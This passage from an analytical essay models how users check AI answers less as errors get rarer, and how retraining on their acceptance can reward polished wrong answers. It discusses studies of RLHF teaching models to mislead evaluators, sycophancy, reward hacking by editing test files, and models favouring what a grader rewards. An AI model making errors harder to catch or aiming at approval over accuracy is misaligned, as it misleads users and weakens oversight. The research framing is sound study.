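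When preferences change, the makers also have to decide whose judgement counts. A viewer who now watches mostly cooking may be happy with the recommendations, although the same person would have found them dull a year earlier. Asking only current users favours the preferences the system has produced. The company could keep a randomly chosen group on a feed that doesn't adapt to them, and compare what that group and other viewers watch and say they want. It could also show viewers how their viewing has changed and ask whether they are glad of it.

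## Predicting how much users will keep checking

Because users may check less when errors become rarer, the company needs to forecast the catch rate v for a version that nobody has used yet. It can start by working out how long a sensible user would check, and then ask how real users differ.

### The best time to spend checking

Suppose an answer is wrong with chance q. If it is wrong, the user needs κ (kappa) minutes on average to find the error, and t minutes of checking find it with chance

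v = 1 − e^(−t/κ).

This formula assumes that the search never gets easier or harder as it goes on. With κ = 5, each minute has an 18% chance of finding an error that earlier minutes missed, so five minutes catch 63% of errors and ten catch 86%. A caught error takes R minutes to repair. An escaped error costs c minutes of trouble later, where c is more than R. The user's expected cost in minutes is

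t + q[vR + (1 − v)c].

Checking is worthwhile as long as another minute saves more than a minute. After t minutes, the chance that the answer still contains an unfound error is q·e^(−t/κ). Further checking finds that error at a rate of 1/κ per minute, and finding it saves c − R. The user should therefore stop when

q·e^(−t/κ) × (c − R)/κ = 1.

The first factor is also the share of answers that end up as escaped errors. At the best stopping point, that share must equal

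q* = κ/(c − R),

and solving for t gives

t = κ·ln(q/q*).

The catch rate is then v = 1 − q*/q. If q is below q*, even the first minute of checking is not worth the time, so the user should not check at all.

Suppose κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so an escaped error takes ten hours to undo. Then q* = 5/590, or about 0.85%.

| Error rate, q | Best checking time | Catch rate, v | Escaped errors | Acceptance rate |
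|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 91.5% | 0.85% | 90.8% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83.1% | 0.85% | 95.8% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 57.6% | 0.85% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15.3% | 0.85% | 99.8% |
| 0.5% | 0 minutes | 0% | 0.50% | 100% |

The user's catch rate falls from 91.5% to 15.3% as the assistant's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, even though the user is neither lazy nor mistaken. The better assistant saves the user 11.5 minutes per answer, but exactly as many errors go uncaught. Uncaught errors become rarer only when the error rate q drops below q*, the threshold below which the user stops checking.

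Bernard Koopman developed the mathematical theory of search for the US Navy in the 1940s and 1950s. It recommends searching only the places where the target is likely enough to be, until the chance of having missed it is the same in each. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applied the theory to people who check AI drafts and derived the results above. He notes that a 2026 model by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi is close to his, but uses utility instead of minutes as its measure.

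For this user, the acceptance rate remains a surprisingly good proxy for accuracy. It equals 1 − q + q*, so it rises by one point for each point that the error rate falls, even as the catch rate collapses. It overstates accuracy by q*, but this doesn't affect comparisons between versions as long as q* stays the same. The proxy fails when a release changes κ, c or R, the quantities that the makers would look for when applying the Lucas critique. If polished wording doubles κ to 10, q* doubles to 1.7%, and acceptance rises by 0.85 points although the answers are no better.

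In that case the user also checks for longer, 17.7 minutes instead of 12.3, but twice as many errors go uncaught. A company that measured only how long people spend on answers would think they had become more careful.

These numbers suit a business report more than everyday questions. For film trivia, checking an answer might take two minutes and repairing an error one, while an error the user misses might waste five. Then q* is 2/4, so checking is worthwhile only if the assistant is wrong more than half the time.

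### When users misjudge the error rate

The table assumes that users know q. Suppose they believe it is q/m, so that m = 10 means they think the assistant makes a tenth of its actual errors. If they still check at all, they check for κ·ln m minutes less than they should, and escaped errors rise from q* to m·q*.

The extra errors cost (m − 1)·q*·(c − R) minutes, and since q*·(c − R) is κ, this equals κ(m − 1). Subtracting the time saved gives a net loss per answer of

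κ(m − 1 − ln m).

With the numbers above and a true error rate of 10%, users who believe the rate is 1% check for 0.8 minutes and catch 15% of errors. They miss errors in 8.5% of answers, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes per answer, while the acceptance rate rises to 98.5%. Users who expect ten times too many errors lose only 7 minutes, so in this model underestimating the error rate is much worse than overestimating it.

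The catch rate alone therefore can't show whether users are overreliant, meaning that they check less than the error rate and the stakes warrant. Many researchers use a simpler definition. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), for example, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI predictions. By that definition, someone who sensibly skips a check on a 99.5% reliable system counts as overreliant each time the system is wrong.

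The makers can use the model to separate the two cases if they know κ, R and c. A user who catches a share v of errors is acting as if the error rate were q*/(1 − v). In the earlier example, a new version halved the error rate to 5% and the catch rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6. If q* is 0.85%, the best catch rate at a 5% error rate is 0.83, so some of that fall was sensible. But users with a catch rate of 0.6 are acting as if only 2.1% of answers were wrong.

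Users have trouble correcting such a belief because they learn about errors mainly by checking. At an error rate of 1%, a user who checks each answer for 0.8 minutes finds an error in about one of every 660 answers. If a bad update raised the error rate to 10%, the same user would find an error in only one of every 66 answers and miss one in every 12. Establishing that an assistant is good enough to use unchecked takes much more work. Lijo calculates that a user would need to fully check 352 answers in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%.

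Lijo tested how a false error rate affects AI reviewers. A Claude model checked one-page briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings, and could look up the source of any figure. Some briefs had one planted error. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

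When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer mostly looked up everything or nothing. It made no lookups in three quarters of reviews at 2%, and it checked every line in all reviews at 10% and above. When the instructions gave a rate of 3% but the true rate was 30%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. None got through when the instructions gave the true rate. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped, because in 26 of 40 reviews the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then looked up nothing.

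The reviewer followed the incentives in its prompt, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic more than it tests judgement. It used one model and planted errors, and involved no people. But every review that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it, so the extra errors all came from not looking up those lines.

The evidence about people is harder to interpret. Lijo reanalyses a randomised experiment in which management consultants worked on a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI got it right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes, while those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting got it right 60% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. Overtrust would produce this pattern, but so would accurate beliefs about GPT-4's reliability combined with low stakes, because a wrong answer in an experiment has little consequence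 for the consultant. Lijo suggests telling participants the error rate, or varying the stakes, to separate the two explanations.

### Other ways of finding errors

The result that the rate of escaped errors stays constant depends on the shape of the detection curve. Lijo's derivation also assumes that users read for a fixed time even after finding an error. If they stop at the first one, slightly more errors escape with a better system. The rate of escaped errors is 0.60% when q is 30%, 0.77% when it is 10% and 0.84% when it is 2%.

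The result can be very different if users work through a checklist. Suppose that checking a whole answer takes ten minutes, with the error equally likely to turn up at any point. Every minute of checking is then equally useful, so the user should check everything or nothing. With R = 10 and c = 600, a full check is worthwhile when q is above 10/590, or 1.7%. At an error rate of 2%, the user checks everything and catches every error. At 1.5%, the user checks nothing, so 1.5% of answers contain an escaped error. The final answers are worse even though the assistant has improved and the user has made the best choice in both cases.

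Users may also be unable to find some errors, however long they search. Suppose this is true of a fifth of errors. The user then stops when the findable errors are down to q*, and the total error rate left is 0.2q + q*. This is 2.8% when the assistant's error rate is 10% and 1.8% when it is 5%, so in this case a better assistant does lead to better final answers.

Scientific programming probably resembles this last case. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 researchers' accounts of a recent task in which they had used AI to help with code. About 53% said that they ran the code to check it, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% had another person review it. Running code reveals crashes, but a researcher who doesn't know what the right number looks like won't notice a plausible wrong one. The researchers' confidence in their checking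 was not reliably linked to the methods they reported, but it was linked to their confidence in the tool and in themselves.

Overtrust leads to less checking and more escaped errors under any of these curves. The benefit of an extra minute of checking is the believed error rate multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on belief, so a lower believed rate can never justify a longer check. Lijo confirmed this with two other curves, one where the search gets harder over time and one where it gets easier. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the overtrusting user checked for less time and missed more errors. In the twelfth, there was no difference.

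### When somebody else pays for the error

In the model, the user counts the full loss from an escaped error, but employees often bear only part of it. If the total loss is 600 minutes but only 60 fall on the person who could have caught the error, that person's threshold q* is 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. At an error rate of 10%, the employee rationally checks nothing, and every error escapes.

This may help to explain the results of a field experiment in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, in which 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés. A random subset received AI recommendations of randomly varied quality. According to an account quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, the recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, and the researcher knew the true scores from an international test of adult skills. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications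 less accurately than those with the worse AI, who spent more time on each résumé, were less likely to accept the recommendation automatically, and improved over time.

The basic model predicts that users will put in less effort when the AI is better, as Dell'Acqua's own model does. It also predicts that the final answers will be at least as good, but the recruiters' answers were worse. Overtrust could explain the difference, and so could a sudden drop in checking like the one in the checklist example. The recruiters also would not have to work with whoever they picked, so they had little to lose from a bad choice.

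Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend this reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and falls much more slowly. Firms then find it profitable to use unchecked work, because they keep the gains and others share the risk. In the longer run, the model also has fewer people acquiring the expertise to check anything, because AI takes over the routine work on which junior staff learn. The argument is theoretical and assumes the gap between the two costs instead of estimating it.

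### What the model leaves out

In the model, the user decides afresh how long to check each answer. Real users form habits, which may not change when the assistant does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of prompts asking to run a command. Most commands are safe, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The company also hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

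Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop within a session, which looks like fatigue, comes from comparing different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. All the testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, which lowered the stakes. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making the case for replacing manual approval with an automated check. Even so, 13.6% is very low for a command the company describes as clearly dangerous.

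Some users decide once to stop checking certain commands. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the agent's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. The catch rate for those commands stays at zero even if the error rate changes.

**Rare errors.** In the model, κ doesn't depend on how common errors are, but Lijo cites a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, who found that people searching images often miss targets that rarely appear. Suppose κ doubles from 5 to 10 minutes when the error rate falls from 10% to 2%. The threshold q* then rises to 1.7%, the best checking time falls to 1.7 minutes, and the user catches 15% of errors instead of the 58% they would catch if κ had stayed at 5 minutes. The user misses twice as many errors as before, even though the assistant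 makes only a fifth as many.

Besides raising κ, fluent wording can make users think there are fewer errors to find. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took a fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. It also describes experienced developers who treat a coding agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. This position paper argues that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight needs, drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practised its operator is when something goes wrong.

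The best evidence for loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a fall of 6 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

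The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. The study also measured how well doctors work alone, whereas the catch rate concerns errors that the AI makes. But a doctor who has become worse at spotting growths will also be worse at spotting the ones the AI misses, which corresponds to a rise in κ in the model.

Training with AI may have the opposite effect on beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had learned with AI detection later scored better on quality measures than those trained conventionally. The study compared past records of only six doctors, so individual differences could easily explain the result.

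A user with a deadline may not have the 12 minutes that are optimal in the model. If users can spend at most two minutes on an answer, they catch 33% of errors whenever the optimal time is longer than that. Escaped errors are then 6.7% at an error rate of 10% and 1.3% at 2%. Under a time limit, a better assistant therefore does reduce escaped errors, so the company does better than it would if they stayed constant, as predicted.

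### Reliance that spreads from user to user

So far each user has decided alone, but seeing colleagues accept answers unchecked can make doing so feel normal. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated this with 400 people on a network. At each of 100 steps, each person solved a task alone, accepted the AI's answer or verified it. They learned whether an answer was right only by verifying it, and accepting it unchecked gave them a vaguer and overly favourable impression.

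When people learned from one another's experience with the AI, their opinions converged, but on average they relied on it as much as before. The outcome changed when Biswas made unchecked use more attractive to people the more of their neighbours had done it. With a weak AI and hard tasks, raising the strength of this influence from zero to 0.6 cut the share of decisions in which people checked the AI's output from 29% to 0.2%, even though the AI was no worse and the people were no less able.

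A simplified version of the model shows how a population could tip. Suppose the share u of people who skip checking in one round leads to a share

1/(1 + e^(3 − 6u))

in the next. When few people skip checking, it is the less attractive choice, and it becomes the more attractive one once half of them do. The share is steady at about 7%, 50% and 93%, but the middle point is unstable. A group that starts with 40% skipping moves to 7%, and a group that starts with 60% moves to 93%. Two companies with the same assistant and similar staff could end up with very different catch rates.

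The full simulation never showed two separate outcomes like this. Differences in people's skill and trust smoothed the transition, and starting from high or low trust led to the same result. Biswas therefore expects checking to decline gradually, which is harder to notice than a sudden collapse. In the model of a single user, making checking easier (lowering κ) always reduces escaped errors above the threshold. In the simulation, making checking much easier raised verification only from 4% to 12%, because the social influence remained. Biswas did not fit the model to data, so neither the speed nor the size of the effect carries over to a real workplace.

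### Users who stay careful, or check too much

Several studies found no sign that people defer to AI when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 test questions on which an AI had low confidence, of which it got 76 wrong. One kind of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the AI had answered correctly. On the others, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, an increase that could be due to chance, so the assistance did no measurable harm. This fits the checking model, because people have strong reason to think for themselves when an AI is wrong more often than right. The result is weak evidence about how people would treat a system that is wrong once in a hundred answers.

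Trust and checking may also be less closely connected than the model assumes. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, mostly students, and 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. People who trusted chatbots more were no less likely to say they did (correlation 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17), perhaps because checking is routine for them. But the correlation became −0.12 when Pyae left out five people who gave the same answer to every question. The survey also used only one question each for trust and checking, which is a crude measure, and people may overstate how much they check.

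The participants did choose sensibly what to check. About 68% said they always verify facts and 52% said the same of numbers, compared with 37% for creative ideas. Claude Code's users behave similarly. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to run single commands. A plan commits the agent to much more work, so a mistake in it does more harm, and checking it once may replace many smaller checks.

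Some people rely on AI too little. *The Decision to Verify* cites a 2024 study in which users hesitated to accept predictions from a model that was substantially more accurate than people. The kind of error users have seen may affect their reliance as much as the number of errors. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two studies in which people rated a system as less accurate after it failed at an easy task than after it failed at a hard one. One error on an easy question could therefore make users keep checking difficult answers for longer than they need to. The time they lose seldom appears in a company's error statistics.

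### Evidence that follows the same people

To predict checking, we need to know whether the same users will check less, or more, once a system changes. Most of the evidence instead compares different people or records a single moment. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last one session, which makes it impossible to tell whether an effect persists.

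Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used its coding agent for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but only about a third of interruptions were to supply missing context or corrections. Others happened because the agent was slow or the user wanted to do the next step themselves. The comparison is also between people with different amounts of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the product enough to stay.

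Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed people at a German institute three times over six months for *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026). Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%. On the hardest of four mathematical problems, participants' belief that they had the right answer exceeded their accuracy by 35 points. But the three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, some people joined or left between surveys, and there was no comparison group.

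| Evidence | Period | Same people throughout? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers with a planted command (Anthropic) | One session | No, one command each | Catch rate |
| Coding agent usage (Anthropic) | Months | No, grouped by experience | Approval settings and interruptions |
| Three surveys (Hümmer and colleagues) | Six months | Partly | Use, confidence and accuracy |
| Recruiters (Dell’Acqua) | 44 résumés | Yes | Effort and accuracy with one AI |
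| Polish doctors (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | Six months | Yes | Detection without AI |

None of these tracked the same users' catch rate from one version of a system to the next. The closest studies appear in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*. In a series of legal decisions, people's trust changed with the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation and the timing of its errors. In a field study, logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time even though they recognised its flaws. A study that followed chess players found that whether they improved depended on how they chose to use the AI's feedback. All three support the idea that users keep adjusting, but none shows how many errors users would catch after a release.

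A direct test would give the same people answers with known errors for several weeks, change the error rate, tell only some of them about the change, and continue for several more weeks.

Until a company has run such a test, it can only forecast a range. Suppose a new version cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%, while κ, R and c stay at 5, 10 and 600. The table shows three ways that users who had been spending the optimal amount of time on checking might respond.

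| Users' response | Checking time | Catch rate | Escaped errors | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep checking as before | 12.3 minutes | 91.5% | 0.4% | 95.4% |
| Adjust to the true rate of 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83.1% | 0.85% | 95.8% |
| Believe the rate is now 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15.3% | 4.2% | 99.2% |

The first two responses are hard to distinguish by acceptance alone, and the proxy still works well under both. The third would make the release look most successful, although users would let through five times as many errors as with the old version.

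## Retraining on feedback from users who check less

A company whose users accept 99.2% of answers may train the next version of its system on those acceptances. The errors that users let through then count as successes in the training data.

Developers usually train on people's judgements with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer, and developers fit a reward model to these choices. The reward model gives each answer a score R and predicts that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + exp(R_B − R_A)). If A scores 1 higher than B, the model predicts that about 73% of people prefer A. Developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In iterated RLHF, they repeat the process with fresh judgements of the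 newest version's answers. Some companies instead train directly on whether users accept an output, as Cursor does with its code suggestions.

### What removing an error earns

If a system's error rate is q and users catch a share v of its errors, the acceptance rate is 1 − qv. While users check as they do now, cutting q by one percentage point raises acceptance by v points. If users catch 90% of errors, removing ten errors adds nine acceptances. If they catch 15%, it adds only one or two, because users would have accepted most of the wrong answers anyway.

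Comparisons also become less informative as raters check less. Suppose a rater sees one right answer and one wrong one, spots the error with probability v, and otherwise picks at random. The rater prefers the right answer with probability v + (1 − v)/2 = (1 + v)/2. A reward model that fits these choices scores the right answer higher by ln((1 + v)/(1 − v)). The table takes its values of v from the checking model, in which users know the average error rate and check for the best length of time.

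| Average error rate | Catch rate v, and acceptance gained per error removed | Raters who prefer the right answer | Lead in the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 | 95.8% | 3.1 |
| 5% | 0.83 | 91.5% | 2.4 |
| 2% | 0.58 | 78.8% | 1.3 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 57.6% | 0.3 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 50.0% | 0 |

This weakening doesn't show up in the acceptance rate. In the checking model, acceptance still rises by one point for each point the error rate falls, until users stop checking. But only v of that point comes from removing errors that users would have caught. The remaining 1 − v comes later, when users learn that errors are rarer and check less. Training that scores one answer at a time rewards only the first part.

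Making errors harder to catch also raises acceptance, by q points for each point that v falls. The gain is very small on a typical question with an error rate of 1%. On a hard question, where the assistant is often wrong, making errors harder to catch can raise acceptance more than trying to get the answer right.

### When a polished wrong answer scores better

Suppose developers train the assistant on acceptance alone, minus a charge for computing time. On a hard task, honest work produces a right answer 70% of the time, users catch its errors at rate v, and the effort costs 0.05. The expected score is

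1 − 0.3v − 0.05 = 0.95 − 0.3v.

The assistant could instead produce a polished answer that is always wrong, takes no effort and looks so convincing that users catch it at only half the usual rate. That scores

1 − 0.5v.

Honest work wins when 0.2v is more than 0.05, or v is above 0.25. In the checking model, with q* at 0.85%, v drops below 0.25 once the average error rate is under 0.85%/0.75, or about 1.1%.

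Improving the assistant on easy tasks can therefore change what it does on hard ones. Suppose 2% of tasks are hard, and a new version cuts the error rate on the easy ones from 1% to 0.4%. Users then check answers less carefully, and the next round of training favours the polished answer on every hard task.

| | Before the improvement | After it | After the assistant switches to polish |
|---|---|---|---|
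| Average error rate | 1.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Catch rate for ordinary errors | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Acceptance rate | 99.27% | 99.86% | 99.80% |
| Escaped errors | 0.85% | 0.85% | 2.2% |

The switch lowers acceptance by only 0.06 points, which the saving in effort outweighs, while escaped errors more than double. Users would find an error in one answer in 490 instead of one in 690, so they could take a long time to notice the change. If they did learn the new error rate, they would check carefully enough for retraining to restore honest work. The average error rate would then drop, and the cycle could start over, like the hospital's readmission predictions that alternated between 0 and 1.

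The most important assumption is that users can't tell hard tasks from easy ones. If they could, they would check answers to hard tasks as carefully as a 30% chance of error warrants, and catch 97% of ordinary errors. Even a user who vaguely suspected a problem, and put the chance of error at 2%, would catch 58%. People do check some kinds of answer more than others, so the danger is greatest for tasks that look routine, such as a tax question that depends on a recent rule change. The assistant, however, must be able to distinguish hard tasks from easy ones, or it couldn't reserve the polished answers for the hard ones.

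The result also depends on the numbers. If honest work has error rate h and costs e, and users catch polished answers at k times the usual rate, honest work wins when

v > e/(k − h),

provided k is greater than h. Without a charge for effort, honest work wins whenever users check at all. If the charge doubles to 0.10, the switch comes at v = 0.5, or an average error rate of 1.7%. If honest work is right only half the time, h equals k and the polished answer always wins. The example also assumes that the stakes and the difficulty of checking are the same for every task, and that training finds whichever behaviour scores best.

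### Feedback that made wrong answers more convincing

Experiments with human evaluators give some support to the assumption that polish halves the catch rate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two language models of 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training. After training, approval rose in all three versions of the experiment, but correctness barely changed.

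| Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs caught before training | Wrong outputs caught after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers: judgements by people without a time limit | 6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Answers: votes by users of a public chatbot comparison site | 9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs: the two simplest of the available tests | 14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

After training, evaluators caught wrong outputs at 0.56 to 0.74 times the earlier rate. If the hard-task example uses these values instead of one half, the switch happens at an average error rate of about 1.0% instead of 1.1%.

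The evaluators were no less diligent than before. They used the full three minutes on the answers both times, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Errors had become harder to find, which corresponds to a rise in κ, the time it takes to find one. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test an evaluator wrote. With a widely used assistant, users could also check less as errors become harder to find. The experiment didn't include a fall in checking.

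These models are small by current standards, and the study covered only two kinds of task. But a related problem arose seven months after the study appeared, when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew for flattering users. The company trains its models on a mixture of signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. OpenAI concluded that a new signal from users' ratings, together with several other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

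The tests OpenAI required before a launch did not include one for sycophancy. The company has since said it will block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That change could help with flattery, which people may tire of, but it would do less about wrong answers that nobody discovers, because the users who received them would remain satisfied.

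The episode shows that user ratings can make a model behave in ways its makers did not intend, even when those ratings are only one of several signals. It is weaker evidence for the hard-task example, because the problem was agreeableness and OpenAI did not report how many errors users caught.

### Repeated rounds with judges who never change

The reward model is itself a proxy, and an assistant can learn to produce answers that the reward model scores highly but people would not, a problem called overoptimisation. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether repeated rounds of feedback and training solve this problem. A fixed model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human judges. In each of four rounds, it compared answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these comparisons, then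 used that reward model to train an assistant with 410 million parameters.

Retraining reduced overoptimisation, but some remained whatever the researchers did. After one round, the judge gave negative scores to assistants that had moved far from their starting point. After four rounds, assistants that had moved comparably far still had positive scores. Most methods gained little after the third round. The best approach was to train each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restart the assistant from the original model each time. When the researchers instead continued from the latest assistant, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.

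The experiment by Wolf and colleagues is a partial example of performative prediction, though they mention the concept only as related work on feedback loops. Each assistant θ determines which answers the judge sees, so the comparisons form a distribution D(θ). But the judge applies the same standard throughout, so the result shows that reward models can partly catch up with a changing assistant when judges stay equally careful.

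Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, studied how the loop can fail even with a fixed judge. Standard training treats the current reward model as given, but the assistant's answers become training data for the next reward model and so affect future scores. When training ignores this effect, the assistant can exploit mistakes in the reward model and produce data that reinforce them, which Gauthier, Bach and Jordan call alignment collapse.

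They derived the missing term and proposed adding it back, a method they call foresighted policy optimisation. In a simplified form, the corrected score of an answer is

r − γ(r − U)g.

Here r is the reward model's score, U is the answer's true value, g measures how much one training step on the answer changes its score, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a flattering answer has a score of 0.9 and a true value of 0.4, while a plain one has 0.7 for both. Standard training favours the flattering answer. If γg is 0.5, the corrected scores are 0.65 for the flattering answer and 0.70 for the plain one, so training with the correction favours the plain answer.

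Developers rarely know U, so a second version estimates the overrating from how the reward model changed in its latest update. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, the method treats the answer as overrated and lowers its score a little further.

They tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, over 500 rounds. A frozen model of the same size supplied the preferences. Another AI model then compared the resulting assistants on 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods.

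| Comparison with standard training | Won | Lost | Tied | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction that uses the judge's true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63% |
| Correction estimated from the reward model's updates | 242 | 201 | 374 | 55% |

A company could use only the second version, which has a modest advantage. It won 30% of all comparisons and lost 25%. The mathematics also assumes that the reward model has a single best fit, which is not true of large neural networks in general.

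The results of Gauthier and colleagues and those of Wolf and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In smaller simulations, Gauthier and colleagues found that collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what the judge valued, and that larger reward models often did much better. Wolf and colleagues also got better results from larger reward models, particularly when they combined several.

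Gauthier and colleagues explicitly link this to performative prediction. The assistant is the deployed model, the reward model adapts to the data that result from deploying it, and ordinary training settles at a point that can be stable without being optimal. Their remedy works because retraining moves the reward model towards U. With real users, developers would have to use acceptance in place of U, so the remedy would make the reward model better at predicting what users accept, including polished errors.

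Applying the same foresight to users could make matters worse, because users who come to trust an assistant check its answers less, whereas a reward model that learns from an overrated answer corrects itself. If training credited the assistant with users' future acceptance of its answers, that training would reward anything that made users less careful.

Training on comparisons from all rounds might delay the switch to polished answers. Suppose a company holds equal amounts of feedback on versions with error rates of 10%, 5%, 2% and 1%. The average catch rate is 62%, although the newest users catch only 15% of errors. But the early users never saw the polished answers newer versions can produce, so their ratings give little information about those answers.

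No experiment has yet run the full loop of deployment and retraining with people whose checking changes between rounds. Fybish and Susnjak say that one condition for such a loop is that a system learns from the same population that later relies on it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that with AI agents, tired users might approve plans quickly and developers might treat the approvals as success. Training would then favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues don't measure whether this happens.

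### Whether trained systems aim at approval

The hard-task example assumed a system that aims only at acceptance. That assumption matters little while developers keep training on acceptance, because training reinforces whatever users accept, even if the model has no idea of reward. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, studied a simple learner that chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, and keeps count of which choice its environment rewarded. It ends up making each choice as often as the environment rewards it, so it learns bad conduct from a badly designed environment as effectively as it learns good conduct from a good one. Their evidence comes from mathematics and very small neural networks.

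Whether a system aims for approval matters more once training stops. A system that had only picked up habits would keep them, while one that aimed for approval could adjust to how carefully each user seemed to check.

The most relevant evidence is the study by Højmark and colleagues, in which a late checkpoint of o3 kept or broke a promise depending on what it believed the grader rewarded. They also applied the same method to harmless choices of coding style, setting the grader's supposed preference against that of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. They then swapped the two preferences and measured how closely the code followed the grader's. Across four checkpoints and 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence relative to each of the others grew during training, while the relative influence of the other three changed comparatively little.

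Training that rewards cheating strengthened this pull. Redwood Research supplied versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the retrained one. Kimi K2.5's rose only from 2 to 15.

The target here was an automated grader, and late o3 checkpoints sided with it against users. When the researchers trained a model to please users instead, their method clearly detected that aim on only one of four kinds of task. On the other three, the model still leaned slightly towards the grader, which they attribute to weak training and the original model's lean towards graders. So there is good evidence that some training makes models pursue whatever they believe scores them, but much less evidence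 that current assistants pursue users' approval itself. If user acceptance were the main source of reward, the two aims might coincide.

The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues treat the tendency as specific to a setting. A model might follow rough ideas of what pleases people in ordinary conversation and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training.

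### Graders that do not tire

Developers can reply that they don't rely only on users' clicks. They also train on expert labels, tests with known answers and automated graders, whose checks don't become less thorough after a run of correct answers.

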